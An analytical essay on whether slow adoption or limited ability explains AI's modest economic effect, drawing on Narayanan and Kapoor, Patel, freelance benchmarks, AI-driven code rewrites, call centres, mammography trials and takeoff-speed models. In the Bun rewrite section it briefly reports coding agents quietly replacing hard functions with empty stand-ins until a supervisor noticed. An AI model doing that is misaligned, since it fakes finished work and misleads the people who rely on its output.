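If AI has added little to output so far, either people have been slow to use it well or it can't yet do enough of their work. Better models would quickly remove a limit on ability, but they would do much less for firms that are slow to change. Lack of ability was enough to explain why AI had replaced so few workers in October 2025, when the best AI agent (a system that carries out many-step tasks by itself) could complete only about one freelance project in forty to a professional standard. By November 2026 the figure was about two in five, so slow adoption probably now explains more.

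### Four stages

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for slow adoption in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They class AI as a normal technology, like electricity and the internet, and argue that it will transform the economy over decades, as those did, because inventing a method, turning it into a product and getting people to adopt it take different amounts of time.

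Narayanan described four stages in a talk to machine-learning researchers, published as AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). His example was programming. Researchers improve the models, and companies build products on them, such as agents that write and run code. Early users then experiment with the products, often carelessly at first. In the last stage, which he calls adaptation, organisations change how they work. Programmers might write a separate program for each team, and firms might make their own software instead of buying it. Narayanan admits that these examples are speculation, but he thinks adaptation takes decades and has hardly begun even in software, where people took up agents unusually fast.

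His main historical example is the electric motor, which brought most of its gains only after factory owners redesigned their buildings. Electricity companies didn't do that redesign, and he doesn't expect AI companies to reorganise their customers either. He says AI's economic potential is already "not gated by capability". Even if models stopped improving, he thinks firms would transform the economy with them over a couple of decades, as they connected AI to their systems, gave it their experts' unwritten knowledge and got outdated rules changed.

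Speeding up one task may also do little to speed up a whole job. Narayanan estimates that software engineers spent about a third of their work writing and fixing code. They spent the rest deciding what to build, and testing, delivering and being accountable for it. If AI makes the coding ten times faster and nothing else changes, the job takes 2/3 + 1/30, or 70 percent, of the time it used to, so the engineer gets about 1.4 times as much done.

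The two researchers also publish a newsletter called AI as Normal Technology. In a September 2025 guide to their argument, they give air traffic control as an example of institutional delay. It still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernising are obvious. Better equipment has long existed, so a lack of technical capability can't explain the delay.

### "Cope"

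The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, calls the appeal to slow diffusion "cope", slang for a comforting excuse. He thinks people use it to avoid admitting that the models can't yet do most valuable work. If AI systems were like human workers, he argues, companies would take them on more easily than they hire people. A new AI worker could read all of a company's messages and files in minutes. Employers struggle to tell good applicants from bad ones, and a bad hire is expensive, but a company that had found an AI that worked could run more copies of it.

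Patel thinks AI mainly lacks the ability to learn on the job. At a dinner he describes, a biologist said her work involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that they could easily train a model to do that. Patel thinks this missed the difficulty, because each laboratory prepares its slides in its own way, and it wouldn't be worth training one model for a single laboratory's slides and then another for the next small task. A human assistant would learn from a few corrections. Patel thought AI might need another five to ten years to learn as well as people do.

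He also points to revenue. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and he put the AI companies' revenue at about a ten-thousandth of what firms would pay for AI that could do the work. Low revenue can't settle the question, though, because slow adoption or low prices could also cause it. If AI did a tenth of $10 trillion worth of work and its makers charged 1 percent of what a person would cost, they would earn only $10 billion. Patel could reply that firms would buy far more at that price if the AI were good enough.

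### Like a skilled immigrant?

Patel borrows part of his argument from the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Four ways Econ makes people dumber re*. Byrnes observes that new technologies take a long time to change an economy, but skilled and enterprising immigrants join one almost immediately. Nobody has to redesign offices around them, because they look for openings and learn what they need. He expects the same of artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that can found and run companies, do research and learn new skills on its own. He argues that economists tend to miss this because they divide the economy into labour and capital, whereas AGI would be equipment, like capital, that does what workers do.

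Byrnes says that AGI in this sense does not exist yet, so his argument is mainly about the future. It also implies that if today's AI were that capable, it would already be doing far more work.

The comparison with immigrants has weaknesses. Those who get senior jobs within months usually arrive with references and qualifications that employers recognise, while many others start in work well below their abilities. A foreign surgeon generally has to pass new exams before operating, however skilled she is. Companies hire people constantly, as Patel says, but mostly into jobs that already come with a manager, a contract and a list of duties. They have much less practice arranging these things for AI.

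Employers and customers can also hold a person responsible. A patient can sue a doctor for malpractice, and a professional body can take away a licence. Narayanan mentions companies that rushed to automate and then faced legal liability, for instance when an agent deleted the data a business was running on. A firm can partly solve this by having an employee approve the AI's work, as a law partner approves a junior's. But the employee has to read and understand all of it, which limits how much they can approve in a day.

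Narayanan would also object to the goal, because he thinks a future in which AI owns and runs companies would be dystopian even if the AI behaved as its makers intended. He wants policy to prevent it. He and Kapoor describe their thesis as both a prediction and a prescription. They want some of the delay they expect, so tests of AI's abilities can't show how long it will last.

### Seventy percent accuracy

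Some of the best evidence for Patel's side comes from Narayanan and Kapoor's own research. People who struggle to use AI at work most often complain that it is unreliable. In a paper described by Berkman Klein Center (2026), the two and their colleagues argue that developers should measure reliability separately from accuracy. They look at whether an agent gives consistent results, copes with small changes in its surroundings, detects its own mistakes, and fails in ways that people can repair.

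The agent benchmarks that Narayanan's team examined would give the same score to two agents that save an office very different amounts of time. Suppose an office has 100 invoices to process, each takes a person ten minutes, and each agent gets 70 of them right. The first agent always succeeds with domestic invoices and always fails with foreign ones, so the office can give it the 70 domestic ones and spend 300 minutes on the rest, instead of 1,000 minutes on all of them. The second fails unpredictably, so someone has to check all 100. At four minutes each, checking takes 400 minutes and redoing the 30 failures takes another 300, for a total of 700. If checking takes seven minutes per invoice, the second agent saves no time.

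The team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Narayanan gave these figures in July 2026, so they don't cover the models released that autumn.

He counts unreliability among the barriers that firms will gradually overcome as they adopt AI. But an office that tries an agent, finds that it fails at random and goes back to its old method is right to wait, like a farmer whose fields were too small for a mechanical reaper. Lack of ability seems a better description of this case than slow adoption.

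Knowledge that experienced staff have never written down is harder to classify. Narayanan and Patel agree that today's models lack it, but Narayanan thinks people will have to make it available to the models, while Patel thinks a capable AI would pick it up by itself, as a new employee does. Licensing laws are easier to classify as a barrier to adoption, because even a more capable model would need permission.

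Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, add to the evidence that AI's abilities still limit its economic effect. They see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to check, where it has improved rapidly, and its performance on long, open-ended tasks. They asked leading AI agents to do open-ended research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers.

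### From 2.5 to 41.3 percent

If AI's economic effect is limited by what it cannot yet do, we should see use jump soon after models improve, especially for tasks they have just become good enough to do. If it is limited by slow adoption, we should see people underusing AI even for tasks it already does well, and use should keep growing for years even if models stay the same.

Mazeika and colleagues introduced the most direct measure of ability for this question in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025). They gave AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent did this on 2.5 percent of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported a score of 41.3 percent for its newest model.

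A rise like this could cause a sudden jump in use. Suppose a freelancer charges $600 for a project. A client can first spend $120 to have an agent try it, made up of $20 for the computing and $100 worth of her own time to write instructions and judge the result. If the agent fails, she pays the freelancer as well. Her average cost is then 120 + 600 × (the agent's chance of failure):

| Agent | Projects done to a professional standard | Client's average cost |
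|---|---|---|
| None, freelancer only | – | $600 |
| Best agent, October 2025 | 2.5% | $705 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra, November 2026 | about 21% | about $594 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 41.3% | about $472 |

With these prices, the agent is worth trying only if it succeeds more than a fifth of the time. A client who ignored agents was making a sensible choice in 2025 but losing money by late 2026. But if judging the result took $400 worth of her time, even the best agent would raise her average cost to about $772. AI may therefore spread quickly in work that people can check at a glance and slowly in work that takes an expert hours to assess.

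The index probably overstates how much ordinary office work AI can do, because a freelance project has a written brief and a clear end. But it measures whether AI can do a project alone, whereas most workers in surveys use AI to help with their own tasks. An agent that fails at a whole project may still save its user an hour.

We can't yet tell whether the jump in ability has led to a jump in use, because the latest surveys of workers date from August 2026, before Anthropic released Fable 5.2. From 2024 to mid-2026, the share of working hours in which Americans used generative AI rose by only about half, while accuracy rose dramatically. That fits slow adoption, but it also fits limits on what AI can do, since Narayanan found that reliability improved much less than accuracy.

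Epoch AI found that one in five employed Americans delegated whole pieces of work to AI in July 2026. Tracking that share through 2027 would be a better test. If AI's ability was the main limit, the share should rise steeply, first among people whose work is easy to check. If it rises by only a few points, slow adoption will look like the stronger explanation.

### Tasks that AI already does well

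Reading documents is a good case for the other prediction, because chatbots have been good at summarising text for years. Gathering technical information from documents had the highest AI use of any task in the survey by Bick and colleagues, but about four in ten of the people who did it didn't regularly use AI for it. Some of them may have had confidential documents or good reasons to distrust the summaries. But lack of ability probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since most people doing the same task had found AI useful.

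Doctors have also been slow to use AI for some tasks. In their newsletter, Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but often for jobs such as transcribing dictated notes. In 2024, about 12 percent had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 percent the year before. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is a sensible use even for unreliable AI, since a doctor can ignore a bad suggestion and a good one may help catch a mistake. This evidence is dated, because the models of 2024 were much weaker than today's.

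ChatGPT's "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, had been out for almost a year when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Fewer than 1 percent of users used them on any given day, according to the same newsletter. GPT-5 chose automatically when to think, and use rose dramatically. The earlier low use was probably due partly to access, because most people had the free version of ChatGPT. But the case doesn't fit either explanation neatly, because people had left an existing ability almost unused, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, yet a better product largely solved the problem without slow change in institutions.

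Narayanan also points to jobs that have persisted despite capable AI. Machine translation came close to human quality nearly a decade ago, but the number of human translators has stayed roughly stable. Around the same time, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted that radiologists would be almost extinct within five years. Radiologists have adopted AI enthusiastically, and their numbers have grown.

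We can learn little about slow adoption from these cases, because the number of translators could hold steady whether or not they use AI. Radiology suggests that people can adopt a tool widely without losing their jobs, partly because demand rises when a task becomes faster and cheaper. In other fields, the extra work may not be worth much. AI has made it easier to file lawsuits, for example, which gives lawyers on the other side more to do. Narayanan and Kapoor think competition of this kind can use up the gains from AI in law and scientific research. If so, AI's effect on the economy could be smaller than we would expect from its abilities, even where people use it heavily.

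### Has either side changed its view?

Narayanan and Kapoor used to dismiss the feeling that AI was spreading unusually fast as a bias, since whatever change people are living through seems the biggest. By September 2025 they thought the feeling had a real cause. In the 1990s people waited for computers and internet connections to become cheaper, and learned to use them gradually. New AI abilities reach everyone at once, so people constantly have to decide whether to use them. Still, they think this has probably made AI spread only slightly faster.

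They also pay more attention now to AI that improves itself. In 2025 they said they had hardly discussed it because it would not remove the obstacles outside the laboratory, but admitted it would make their thesis more likely to be wrong. By November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan were starting a research organisation whose first agenda item was measuring progress towards self-improving AI. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly.

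Kapoor and colleagues still expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit AI's effects more than gaps in its abilities do. But they now say that finding a bottleneck should be the start of the analysis. If clinical trials hold up new medicines, for instance, they want to know how to make trials faster. Their forecast therefore depends partly on how well reformers like them succeed.

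In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens thinks they are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. But she objects to their inference that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies because its effects arrive gradually at first.

Patel has changed his idea of what counts as general intelligence. He writes that if he had seen Gemini 3 (Google's leading model of late 2025) in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of knowledge work. Since it hadn't, he concluded that work takes more kinds of intelligence than he had realised. But slow adoption would have produced the same result. Anyone who treats every year of low revenue as proof that the models lack something could never discover that firms were slow to adopt them.

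Narayanan and Kapoor have a similar problem. They wrote in 2025 that a new breakthrough shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of their view, since their view concerns what happens after a breakthrough. By that reasoning, even a score of 100 percent on the Remote Labor Index would not count against it. They accept that highly capable agents would make their ideas about the remaining barriers harder to defend, and the models of late 2026 have started to do that.

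Patel expects that by 2030 AI companies will have made significant progress on AI that learns from experience and will be earning hundreds of billions of dollars a year, but will not have automated all knowledge work.

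## Which of the old frictions does AI avoid, and which does it still meet?

AI avoids most of the frictions that once kept people from starting to use a new tool. Almost anyone can try it without a teacher or new equipment, and AI agents have begun to do the conversion work that used to make firms wait. But firms still have to reorganise before they gain much, somebody has to check what AI produces, and regulators still decide where people may use it. A company or government can also withdraw a model from people who already depend on it, a risk that merchants with their own ledgers never faced.

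### "Don't make any mistakes"

People can ask a chatbot for a summary in ordinary words, without the schooling that the new digits required. In *Generative AI at Work* (2023), Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents and found that software suggesting replies raised the number of problems they solved per hour by 14 percent. New and less skilled agents gained 34 percent, while the most experienced gained almost nothing. Its suggestions reflected the habits of the best agents, so newcomers needed no special skill to benefit from the software.

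Skill still helps with larger jobs. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript software, and in May 2026 he used Anthropic's Claude to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust. Sumner explains in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that he spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each pattern in the old code should look in the new one, had Claude write the answers up as a guide, and tried the method on 3 files before starting on all 1,448. When some agents began replacing difficult functions with empty stand-ins, he noticed and changed their instructions.

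Sumner had written the first version of Bun himself and had once translated a similar program by hand. Few programmers could have supervised the work as well, so his results are a poor guide to what a typical programmer would achieve.

AI is cheap to try but expensive to use heavily. Van Eyck (2026) reports in a newsletter for programmers, *Agentic Engineering Weekly for October 2–10, 2026*, that the median company pays $12 for an employee's AI subscription, while at the leading firms agents now submit more code changes than people do. Sumner's project used about $165,000 worth of AI at list prices, or $15,000 a day. Spreadsheet users in the 1980s paid once for a computer and a program, then could use them all day at almost no extra cost.

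### Half a million lines in eleven days

Offices were slow to leave Lotus 1-2-3 partly because switching meant redoing old work. Software companies faced the same problem on a larger scale when they wanted to change programming languages, but AI agents can now do much of that rewriting.

Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig. Sumner's agents worked in groups of four: one wrote the code, two looked for errors in it, and the fourth made corrections. The reviewers saw only the changed code, not the writer's reasoning. Up to 64 agents worked at once. They translated every file into Rust before any of the new code worked, then fixed about 16,000 errors found by Rust's compiler, the program that turns code into something a computer can run. Finally, they worked through the failing tests. Sumner merged the result eleven days after he started.

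GitHub, which Microsoft owns, took a slower approach to rewriting the software that runs its Copilot coding agent. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026), by the Microsoft engineer Stephen Toub, describes how he replaced one component at a time while his colleagues kept adding features. The team shipped 135 releases during the project, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026).

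| | Bun | GitHub's Copilot agent software |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 535,496 lines of old code | more than 800,000 lines of new code |
| Time | 11 days | about 14½ weeks |
| Cost of the AI | about $165,000 | about $120,000 |
| Engineers' estimate without agents | three engineers for about a year | a whole team for a year or two |
| Method | everything at once | 128 separate sets of changes |

If an engineer costs $200,000 a year, translating Bun by hand would have cost about $600,000, plus a year without new features. If the change was worth $300,000 to the company, it made sense with agents but not by hand. Sumner says the realistic alternative was to leave Bun in Zig. *Making the migration affordable* (Downie, 2026) quotes Toub making the same point: "agents made an entire category of project feasible". As with the mechanical reaper, a lower cost made switching worthwhile for more users.

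Both accounts come from interested parties. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells Claude, and GitHub sells Copilot. Their estimates of how long people would have taken are guesses, since nobody attempted the work without AI. Toub also had help, despite the publicity about a single engineer. His teammates reviewed the work and built the connections to other software (Jovanović, 2026, *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*). But people do use the new programs. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, has run on the Rust version of Bun since June.

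These companies were adopting Rust, but their cases matter for the spread of AI because many firms have to connect AI to old systems before it can do much for them, and agents could do some of that work too.

### A million checks

Translating a program is an unusually good job for agents because the old program shows what the new one should do. Sumner also had a large set of automatic tests that run parts of the program and compare the results with the right answers. The tests were written in a third language, so they worked on both versions. A full run on one system made 1,386,826 checks. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23, and the agents kept working until none failed.

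The quality of the tests matters more as agents write more code. If agents make 100 mistakes in a translation, tests that catch 95 percent leave 5 for users to find, while tests that catch 30 percent leave 70. Even Bun's million checks missed some mistakes, and Sumner lists 19 known faults that the rewrite introduced, all since fixed. One arose because Zig always ran the code inside a certain kind of check, while Rust left the similar-looking check and the code inside it out of the finished product. The translated line therefore worked in developers' copies but did nothing in users' copies.

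Many old systems in banks and government offices are much harder to translate. Osmani (2026) explains in *Brownfield Agentic Engineering* that the code of an old system no longer fully describes how it behaves, because other teams rely on habits and workarounds that nobody wrote down. When Downie moved his own blogging software to a new framework, he had to keep old web addresses and users' existing passwords working.

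In *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, a software researcher responds to a Microsoft job advert that set a target of a million lines of code per engineer per month, calling it "dangerously naive" to suggest that a few engineers with AI could modernise a system of many millions of lines within months. Sumner's pace over eleven days was faster than the advert's target, but he had the tests and knew the program thoroughly. An insurer that wants AI to handle claims has no comparable set of tests that defines a fair settlement.

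### Call centres keep hiring

Some evidence suggests that AI, like the electric motor, brings its full benefits only after firms redesign their work. *The State of AI* (2025), a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, compared 25 practices and found that redesigning workflows had the strongest link with profit from generative AI. Only 21 percent of respondents whose organisations used generative AI said they had fundamentally redesigned at least some of their workflows. The evidence is weak because respondents judged their own results, successful firms may have more money to spend on redesign, and McKinsey sells advice on it.

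Call centres should be among the easier places to reorganise, because they log every call and their staff leave so often that managers could cut jobs without dismissing anyone. According to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026), call-centre employment is 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak and has fallen year on year for eight straight quarters. The fall began in rich countries. In middle-income countries, call-centre jobs had grown in step with other office work, but after ChatGPT's release they stalled or declined while other office work kept growing.

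That timing fits AI, although it doesn't prove that AI was the cause. The fall is also small compared with the cuts managers could have made. Contact Center Pipeline (2026), a trade magazine, puts staff turnover in American centres at 30 to 45 percent a year. At 30 percent, a centre that stopped hiring would shrink by 5.3 percent in about two months, but the industry took more than two years to shrink that much. If every centre had raised output per hour by 14 percent and the number of calls had stayed the same, employment would have fallen by about 12 percent.

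Customers may be making more calls, or AI may still handle too few of them, as the sociologist Benjamin Shestakofsky argues (Fortune, 2026). In the same article, the economist Emma Harrington says she thinks AI makes it easier to trade labour between countries by lowering language barriers. If so, some jobs are moving abroad instead of disappearing. The Philippine industry association counted about 60,000 more workers in contact-centre and business-process firms in 2025, according to The Straits Times.

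Managers plan larger cuts. Revelio Labs reports that TP, a global operator, is aiming for €150 to €170 million in annual savings from a programme of AI and cost reduction. It also reports that the head of TaskUs, another operator, thinks AI agents could reduce the cost of customer support by 25 to 50 percent. If they succeed, the 5.3 percent will look like the start of an S-curve. So far, though, a capable assistant has not led call centres to reorganise quickly.

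### Who checks the answer?

Most office work done with AI has no built-in check like the bookkeeper's trial balance, and AI's mistakes can be as well written as its correct answers.

When AI models can't answer a factual question correctly, they differ a lot in how often they give a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis put the rate of wrong answers at 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. In October, it was 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

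Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. The one that guesses on 59 percent of the rest gives about 24 wrong answers, so more than a quarter of its answers are wrong and the user has to check them all. The one that guesses on 4 percent gives 1 or 2 wrong answers and leaves about 38 questions unanswered, so its user can trust almost every answer and look up only the rest. Such a wide difference between leading models suggests that developers could remove much of this friction if they chose to, at least for questions of fact.

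Programmers have gone furthest in handing checking to machines. In *Agentic Engineering Weekly for September 18-27, 2026*, Van Eyck writes that the most productive developers no longer ask whether agents can write the code, but who will verify it and how efficiently. Half of the agents in Sumner's groups only reviewed, although he also read much of the code himself. Jovanović notes that at GitHub no human read all 800,000 lines. Machine checking works where tests can show whether the code is correct. Two AI reviewers help much less when nobody has defined the right answer and they are likely to share the writer's misunderstanding.

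### Five years for one trial

In medicine, someone first has to show that a new method is safe, and the Swedish trial of AI in breast screening shows how long that can take. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* describes how, in the trial, an AI system sorted the scans by risk. One radiologist read the low-risk scans and two read the high-risk ones, with suspicious areas marked. Using the new tool and reorganizing the work around it cut the radiologists' reading by 44 percent. Adding AI as a third reader of every scan would not have reduced their reading at all.

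The trial found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, with no significant rise in false alarms, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a 2026 position paper. Some of the extra cancers might never have harmed anybody, so the researchers also had to count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. That meant following the women for two years. Recruitment began in April 2021, and the full results appeared in *The Lancet* in January 2026.

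Interval cancers were 12 percent less common with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76. With about 53,000 women in each half of the trial, that is roughly 82 cases against 93, a difference that could be due to chance. The trial is good evidence that AI-supported screening misses no more cancers than two radiologists do, but weaker evidence that it misses fewer.

Practice has changed unevenly since then. A Swedish hospital that ran its own earlier trial already uses AI. Its radiologists had been working evenings and weekends to get through the waiting list, according to Healthcare in Europe. In Norway, two radiologists still read every scan while the Norwegian Institute of Public Health's *AIMS Norway* project tests AI in another randomised trial. Britain still uses two human readers too. HospiMedica's *AI Boosts Breast Cancer Detection and Cuts Screening Workload* describes a British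 evaluation of Google's software that covered 175,000 women.

The British results show why a health service might hesitate. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) reports that the AI found 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, against 7.54 for the first human reader, but would have recalled 6.5 percent of women for more tests instead of 5.5 percent. Per 10,000 women, that means about 18 more cancers found and 100 more recalls. Kristina Lång, who led the Swedish trial, told RACGP, the Australian general practitioners' college, that health services should introduce AI cautiously and keep monitoring the results. Her team says at least one radiologist must still read each scan.

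According to a 2026 *Lancet* comment, which France's Institut national du cancer reproduces, an older generation of mammography software did poorly after early adoption, so some of the present delay in radiology is sensible. The delay also means that the evidence is always about an old model. The Swedish trial took nearly five years, while the best agent's score on freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index rose sixteenfold in thirteen months.

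### Waymo on the freeway

Regulators may restrict an AI system even when its average safety record is good. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, in which its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. On 11 November, California nevertheless barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt and paused driverless freeway rides nationwide.

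The ban and the record are consistent, because an average over millions of ordinary miles is a poor guide to what a car does at an unusual roadblock. If a human driver goes round a police car, the state can take away that driver's licence. Waymo's cars share their software, so a fault in one is probably a fault in all, and stopping the whole fleet is a reasonable response. A company can also repair every car with one update. But by the end of November, Waymo had issued two safety recalls and had a fix for only one, according to Carscoops.

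The ban restricted where Waymo's cars could go, but on 18 November they were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. The Ottoman sultans went further and for a long time allowed no Turkish-language press to open.

### Three months behind

AI companies keep their best methods secret, as early printers did, but rivals catch up much sooner. Some developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the researcher Sebastian Raschka estimated that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months for cybersecurity.

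Three months is a short wait for a firm that needs years to reorganise. The wait may matter more if a direct competitor already has the newest model, or if only the newest model can do the task. Sumner had a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which outsiders could not yet use.

Governments can widen the gap. Gergely notes in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that US export controls had made Fable unavailable when he met Sumner. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2 generally, but organisations must apply for Mythos 5.2, a version of the same model with fewer restrictions on cybersecurity and biology. In October 2026 China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, although already published models would be exempt.

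Most people use AI through a company's servers, so the company or its government can cut them off after they have rebuilt their work around it. By contrast, a printer who had learned to cast type kept the skill when his master died, and a spreadsheet program from 1984 still runs on a computer from 1984. Firms can protect themselves by keeping an open-weight model as a substitute, but they then have to pay for powerful computers and accept somewhat weaker results.

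### A verdict on each friction

The table rates each friction against the earlier tools. AI barely faces one of them, the need for other people to adopt the tool too. A client who has never used AI can read a report written with its help, whereas clients had to learn the new digits to read a bill written in them.

| Friction | Verdict | Where it still matters |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Reduced | Large projects, where experts get much more from agents |
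| Equipment | Reduced | Heavy use of agents, which can cost thousands of dollars a day |
| Others must adopt it too | Removed for most uses | Shared systems that several firms would have to change together |
| Converting old software | Reduced | Old systems with few tests and unwritten rules |
| Reorganising work | Unchanged | Most firms, including call centres |
| Checking the results | New in scale | Work where nobody can quickly tell a good answer from a bad one |
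| Law, liability and proof of safety | Unchanged | Medicine, driving and other work that can injure people |
| Secrecy | Reduced | Tasks that only the newest models can do |
| Losing access after adopting | New | Firms that rely on one supplier or on a foreign model |

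## What do adoption lags imply for the speed of an AI takeoff?

Slow adoption limits how fast AI can raise output, because an economy gains only from the AI that people use. It does much less to slow AI research, since a company can use its newest model in its own research without waiting for customers or regulators. AI could therefore become far more capable while growth figures barely change. Adoption still affects the research indirectly, because AI companies need customers or optimistic investors to pay for their computers.

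### Output or ability

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasted decades or centuries, moderate if it lasted months or years, and fast if it lasted minutes to days. AI Impacts, a project that collects evidence about the future of AI, notes that people rarely specify what has to happen for a takeoff to have occurred.

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years means growing by 19 percent a year, compared with about 3 percent recently, so even a "slow" takeoff would bring faster growth than the world economy has ever sustained.

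Christiano expected a slow takeoff, meaning that world output would double over four years before it first doubled over one. He argued that someone will build a slightly worse version of extremely capable AI before anyone builds the real thing, and that this version would already transform the world. But it can do that only if people adopt it quickly. If they take decades, the better version may arrive before output has ever doubled in four years, and output may then double in a single year, which Christiano would count as a fast takeoff.

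Other researchers define takeoff by what AI can do. In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, Tom Davidson estimates the time between AI that could readily do 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could do all of them. By this definition, a takeoff could end before most offices changed how they work.

### How much growth can adoption produce?

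Suppose that full use of AI would raise output by 50 percent, and that the share of this gain achieved so far follows a logistic curve with growth rate r, where r is 4.39 divided by the spread time. The share rises fastest at the curve's midpoint, by r/4 a year, so AI adds at most 0.5 × r/4 of initial output to yearly growth.

| Spread time | r | Peak addition to yearly growth | Gain from full use needed to double output in four years |
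|---|---|---|---|
| 40 years | 0.11 | 1.4 points | no gain is large enough |
| 10 years | 0.44 | 5.5 points | about 320 percent |
| 3 years | 1.46 | 18 points | about 90 percent |

The last column assumes that output would grow by 3 percent a year without AI. A gain of 50 percent can't double output in four years, however fast AI spreads. Even if the whole gain came within four years, output would rise to only 1.5 × 1.13, or 1.7 times its starting level. With a 40-year spread time, use of AI never grows by more than about 12 percent a year, so output never grows by more than about 15 percent a year, however useful AI is.

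The spread time in this calculation is how long the gain takes to spread. The gain depends on how deeply people use AI, and Americans still use it in only a small share of their working hours. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors. The three-year row would require firms to reorganise about as fast as individuals opened accounts, and there is little sign of that yet. The calculation also treats AI's ability as fixed. If AI keeps improving, the possible gain grows while people are still adopting earlier versions.

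### Work that AI does not speed up

As with Narayanan's software engineers, the size of the gain depends more on how much work AI can do than on how fast it does it. Suppose the economy needs all kinds of work in fixed proportions, and AI makes a share f of the work k times faster. If people move to the remaining work, output rises to

1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

times its old level. If AI makes half of all work ten times faster, output rises to 1.8 times its old level. If it makes that half ten thousand times faster, output still doesn't quite double. For a gain of 50 percent, AI would have to do a third of all work at no cost. For the gains in the last column of the table, it would have to do almost half of all work if the spread took three years and about three-quarters if it took ten.

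In practice the limit is less strict, because people buy more of whatever becomes cheap. But some processes are slow for reasons that more intelligence wouldn't change. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports the company's examples: even a self-improving AI couldn't quickly learn what a drug does over decades of use, or hold elections sooner than a constitution allows.

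If AI could do everything people do, no remaining tasks would hold output back. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, works through that case by adding AI output to human output and supposing that AI output triples every year. If AI starts at about 1 percent of human output, total output grows by 2 percent in the first year, then 7, 20, 50 and 100 percent. With a little growth in human output, the economy doubles over the first four years, so this counts as a slow takeoff. Yet annual growth would be an ordinary 2 percent only four years before it reached 100 percent.

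### Adoption inside the laboratory

AI companies avoid many of the obstacles that slow adoption at other firms. Their staff already know how to use the models and can use new models before release. They can test much of their code automatically, and they don't need a regulator's approval to run experiments.

Anthropic reported in a securities filing that Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026). In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. If that share follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 percent, the two figures imply a spread time of about seven months. Two points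 are very few for fitting a curve, and Anthropic's estimate relies on ratings by its own models. Even so, a rise that fast would be hard to explain if old habits were holding back adoption inside the company.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's measurements of how often agents finish research tasks without help. In October, agents completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent at writing the code that runs models for users.

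These rates depend on which tasks researchers choose to give agents. They understate the improvement if researchers now hand over harder tasks than in March, and overstate it if researchers have learned not to give agents tasks they would fail.

Researchers also use AI far more heavily than ordinary office workers do. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the heaviest users reached $23,000 a day, and that OpenAI still considers people central to AI development.

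### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

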